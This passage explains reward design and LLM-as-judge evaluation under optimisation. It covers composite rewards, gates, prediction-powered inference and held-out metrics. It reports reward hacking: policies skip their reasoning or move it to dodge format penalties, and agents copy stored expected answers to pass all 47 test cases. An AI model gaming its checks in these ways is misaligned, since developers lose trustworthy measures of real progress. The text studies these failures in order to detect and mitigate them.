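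Training rewards are often the sum of several such checks. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual rule-based reward as one term for correctness plus another for format. If each is worth one point, a wrong answer in the right format gets one of the two points.

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, designed a composite reward for medical multiple-choice questions. Their policy had to reason in a marked section before answering. Earlier work had found two shortcuts, which were to state the answer in that section without any reasoning and to put the reasoning outside it. Their reward is

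reward = a × correctness − b × early-answer penalty − c × structure penalty,

where a, b and c are positive weights. Correctness is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 if both are wrong. For the early-answer penalty, a small language model measures how closely the reasoning section resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it becomes the penalty. The structure penalty is a fixed amount for writing too many words before the reasoning section.

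Tarek and Beheshti report better-formatted reasoning, less gaming and good accuracy compared with their baselines. However, both penalties measure the form of the reasoning, and neither tests whether it supports the answer. A policy could avoid the structure penalty by moving its reasoning after the marked section, because the rule counts only the words before that section. The early-answer penalty may punish sound reasoning that ends by stating its conclusion.

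The sum also has the weakness that a policy that guesses well can earn more by skipping reasoning than by reasoning badly, even though the reward favours reasoning among correct answers. With illustrative weights of a = 1 and b = 0.5, a correct answer with no reasoning and a similarity of 0.8 earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, while a wrong answer with honest reasoning earns 0.

### Averages and gates

In a weighted average, a gain on one measure can compensate for a loss on another. A gate sets a minimum for each measure and rejects anything below it, however good the other scores are. The table compares two new versions of a hypothetical coding assistant with the current one. The gate requires a version to pass at least 78% of the tests and score at least 60 from the judge.

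| Version | Tests passed | Judge's score | Average | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80% | 60 | 70 | pass |
| New version A | 70% | 90 | 80 | fail |
| New version B | 81% | 66 | 73.5 | pass |

The average ranks version A first, although A fails 50% more tests than the current version. The gate rejects A, and the developer can then choose B for its higher score from the judge.

Giving the tests more weight helps only up to a point. If they have weight w, the average hides a loss in tests whenever

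gain in judge's score > loss in tests × w ÷ (1 − w).

With equal weights, a gain of more than 10 points on one metric hides a 10-point loss on the other. With w = 0.8, hiding that loss takes a gain of more than 40 points. Zhou's policy gained 22 points of acceptance without becoming more accurate, so gains large enough to hide a real loss are plausible.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites work on rewards for individual reasoning steps that traced much of the gaming to summing the rewards across steps. Using the lowest reward among the remaining steps instead reduced gaming substantially, because good steps could no longer make up for a bad one. That experiment changed how the scores were combined, not the kind of evidence behind them, so it supports gates only indirectly.

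Gates also have drawbacks. If a training reward is zero whenever the tests fail, a group of answers that all fail gives GRPO no training signal. The minimum must also allow for sampling error. If a system passes 80% of 200 independent tests, its pass rate has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a minimum of 78% will sometimes reject a version that is just as good. The minimum should be set relative to the original system, because if each new version may score two points lower than the previous one, five versions can lose ten points.

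Wahi's prompt optimisation used a gate of this kind. An edit first had to pass mechanical checks, and a reviewing model could not overrule a failure. These checks stopped three edits that told the agent to read files or run commands and two that added too many examples. The final condition was that the pass rate must not fall, but this was only partly independent of a judge, because in several suites a judge decided which cases passed.

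### Why each added metric becomes a target

The same survey warns that every component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. For example, some of Wahi's agents, tested on 47 contract cases, found stored results containing the expected answers and copied them. They passed all 47 cases, compared with 68.1% without file access. The copying was discovered through a faulty case that could be passed only by reporting an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest analysis would do. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases and investigates any perfect score.

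Adding a check can still be worthwhile, because a bad output then has to get a high score from the judge and also satisfy the rule. But the optimiser searches among the outputs that can do both. Once a test is part of the target, a rising pass rate may mean only that the policy has learned to pass the test, so the developer needs other evidence that the system has improved.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

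People can assess essays and advice that no program can check, but labelling every output is expensive. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small random sample of human labels to correct a judge's average over many outputs:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled outputs − (judge's average − human average on the labelled sample).

Suppose a judge accepts 78% of 5,000 outputs. People label another 200, chosen at random. The judge accepts 160 of these (80%) and the people accept 84 (42%), so the judge overstates quality by 38 points. The corrected estimate is 78% − 38% = 40%. The human labels alone would give 42%, but the judge's higher acceptance rate on the 200 labelled outputs suggests that they were slightly better than the rest.

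*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased at any sample size, if the labelled and unlabelled outputs are independent random samples. With N unlabelled and n labelled outputs, its variance is

variance of the judge's verdicts ÷ N + variance of (judge's verdict − human label) ÷ n.

The first term is tiny when N is large. The second depends on how much the judge's errors vary, not on their average size. If a judge scored every answer exactly 0.3 too high, a single label would be enough to correct it.

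When the judge's errors vary a lot, PPI can be less precise than the human labels alone. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) refines PPI by taking a weighted average of its estimate and the plain human average. With the best weight, this is never less precise than the labels alone. The table applies the paper's formulas to a system that is right 40% of the time, with 200 labels and 5,000 unlabelled outputs. The last two rows use the invented judge introduced at the start, before and after a policy is trained against it.

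| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Standard error, PPI | Standard error, refined | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Accurate judge | 95% | 5% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 880 |
| Invented judge before training | 90% | 30% | 3.2 | 2.8 | 300 |
| Invented judge after training | 90% | 70% | 4.0 | 3.4 | 211 |

The judge's verdicts were worth 100 extra labels before training and about 11 afterwards. Optimising against a judge can therefore destroy most of its value as a measure, even for a developer who corrects it properly.

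PPI can also correct a comparison if each version has its own labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) demonstrates this with made-up conditions. A student tests a plain-writing feature using a judge biased towards long answers. The feature shortens answers, and the judge's scores show no measurable benefit. The student then labels 15 random answers from each version without knowing which version produced them, and the corrected comparison shows that the feature helps. Fifteen labels per version would often be too few.

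An advantage of labels is that nobody has to know in advance what the judge overrates. Correcting for one suspected feature can make a judge worse. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), adjusting for length reduced a judge's success at recovering the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43 on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores. People also preferred the longer summaries, so the adjustment removed useful information.

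*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search engines, where people label single documents but the metric measures a whole page of results. But every version of PPI corrects an average, not the scores of individual outputs, so it can't stop a judge from choosing a bad answer in best-of-n or rewarding one in training. It also treats the human labels as the truth, so if the raters overrate confident answers, the corrected average will have the same bias.

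### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues calculated how much any unbiased correction can save when the judge and the people both give pass-or-fail verdicts. If ρ is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts, a labelled sample becomes worth at most

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

times its size, however many outputs the judge scores. They then proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the system's outputs are. The judge can then at best double the value of the labels, so a developer still needs at least half as many as without it.

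A high agreement rate isn't enough, as an invented example shows. A system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge's verdicts are also correct on 900 of the 1,000 answers. If the judge accepts every answer, its verdicts save no labels. In the best case, it rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. Half of its rejections are then wrong, ρ² is 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge.

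The limit is looser for a better judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, using it can help as much as having up to four times as many labels. A judge can be this much better when checking is much easier than doing the task, or when a strong model judges a weak one. The proof also assumes that the labelled outputs are a simple random sample. Sampling separately from different groups of questions could do somewhat better, but in the experiments it also rarely saved more than half the labels at the frontier.

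The measured savings were mostly below the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the judge saved more than half the labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the saving came close to half for some systems but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. With probabilities, Llama 3.1 405B saved slightly more than half the labels when judging Llama 3 70B, but not when judging the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem depends only on the accuracy of the judge and the system. The theorem matters most when evaluating new leading models, which may be better at the task than any available judge.

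### Why labels expire

A correction is based on the judge's errors on one set of outputs, but optimisation replaces those outputs. For the invented judge, a PPI correction using labels from before training would estimate accuracy after training at 64%, when the true figure is still 40%. Scoring more outputs would make this estimate look more precise but would not correct the error.

A judge's error rates can differ enough between two ordinary models to reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* used Mistral Large to judge answers to biology questions. The judge's true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by 38 percentage points on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 9 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. When the correction for judge error used one set of error rates for both models, a comparison on the biology questions favoured the wrong model with high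 confidence. The correction divides by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates, so any mismatch in error rates distorts the result more when the judge is weak.

Developers therefore need to label a fresh random sample after each round of optimisation, or at least before relying on the score. They can also use new labels to retrain the judge. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer interfaces, describes WebRL, a system that retrains its reward model on the policy's current behaviour. According to the survey, keeping a judge reliable under sustained optimisation is still an open problem.

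### Fitting metrics to human feedback

Human labels can also determine how much weight each metric gets. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with fewer than 100 ratings. A language model proposes criteria for the task and turns them into prompts for a judge. The system adds promising metrics from a library of 48, scores the rated outputs with up to 30 candidate metrics, and keeps the five that best predict the ratings. The final score is a weighted sum of these five.

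AutoMetrics puts all the metrics on a common scale and weights each in proportion to its covariance with the human ratings. This method, partial least squares with one component, still works when there are almost as many metrics as ratings. But if several metrics reward length and the raters liked the longer outputs, each gets a positive weight, so the combined score may count the same preference several times.

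Ryan and colleagues compared the metrics with human ratings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they are unrelated. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, AutoMetrics had the highest tau on all five tasks, but often by a small margin. It scored 0.38 on product descriptions, compared with 0.27 for a single judge, and 0.34 on chatbot answers, compared with 0.33 for a single judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it scored −0.03 on travel plans, which is no better than guessing. On the three datasets large enough to test, adding ratings beyond about 80 hardly helped.

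The AutoMetrics paper also includes a small test of the method under optimisation. An automatic optimiser rewrote the prompt of an airline customer service agent, with 25 tasks for optimisation and 25 held out for testing. The optimiser was guided either by AutoMetrics or by whether the agent had actually completed the task. Over five trials, the average success rate on the test tasks was 60% with the original prompt, 72% after optimising with AutoMetrics and 68% after optimising for actual completion. The gain over the original prompt was statistically significant, but the difference between the two rewards was well within the margin of error.

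This is evidence of real improvement, because task success on the test set did not depend on a judge. However, Ryan and colleagues had fitted the metrics to true task success on the 25 training tasks, not to human ratings, so the result doesn't show that a metric fitted to 80 human ratings would stay reliable when optimised against. The test also changed only a prompt, and heavier training might expose flaws in the metrics that did not show up here.

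### Using a held-out metric

A held-out metric can expose gaming if the optimisation has no access to it. Developers need to withhold the questions and the details of any failures as well as the metric itself. Wahi's system splits the cases once at the start, never shows the held-out ones to the models that write or review edits, and records only their overall pass rate. In machine translation, a reserved learned metric shared too many errors with the one used for selection, so the held-out metric should also rest on different evidence from the judge's, such as hidden tests or human labels.

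The first check should come before optimisation starts, to provide a baseline, and later checks should follow at intervals fixed in advance. In one of Wang's experiments, the judge was half fooled after about 26 steps, so a check every 100 steps would have come too late. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their training judge with stronger models every 25 steps.

A larger sample lets a check detect a smaller divergence. Suppose people label 200 random outputs at the start and 200 new ones at each check. For the invented judge, the estimate of how much the judge-truth gap has grown then has a standard error of about 5 points. Chance alone would rarely produce growth of 10 points, and the gap in that example actually grew by 24. Detecting growth of 5 points would take about four times as many labels.

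The judge's score may rise by ten points while true quality rises by six, so a growing gap alone isn't a reason to stop. In that case, the developer can continue but should report the held-out result. If that result stays flat for two checks in a row while the judge's score climbs, further optimisation is probably wasted and the developer should stop the run. If the held-out result clearly falls, the developer should also go back to an earlier version.

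Wahi's stricter rule gives a warning whenever the training pass rate rises and the held-out rate does not. Most suites large enough to split have only four to eight held-out cases, so one case changes the rate by 12 to 25 points. A real improvement of five points would usually leave the number of held-out passes unchanged, so the warning would often be false. For suites with fewer than 20 cases, Wahi doesn't use held-out cases.

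Each decision based on the held-out metric makes it less independent, because the highest of several noisy results is usually too high. Among 20 versions of a policy that are all 40% accurate, each tested on a different set of 200 labelled questions, the best will look about 6.5 points better than it is. Testing them all on the same 200 questions reduces this effect because it makes their measurement errors more alike. But a developer who keeps changing the prompt or the reward until the held-out score improves will gradually fit the system to those questions.

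The remedy is to keep two sets of questions. The developer uses one during the run to decide when to stop and which version to keep, then measures the chosen version once on the other. If that result leads to more changes, the next final measurement needs new questions, and new human labels where people provide the scores.
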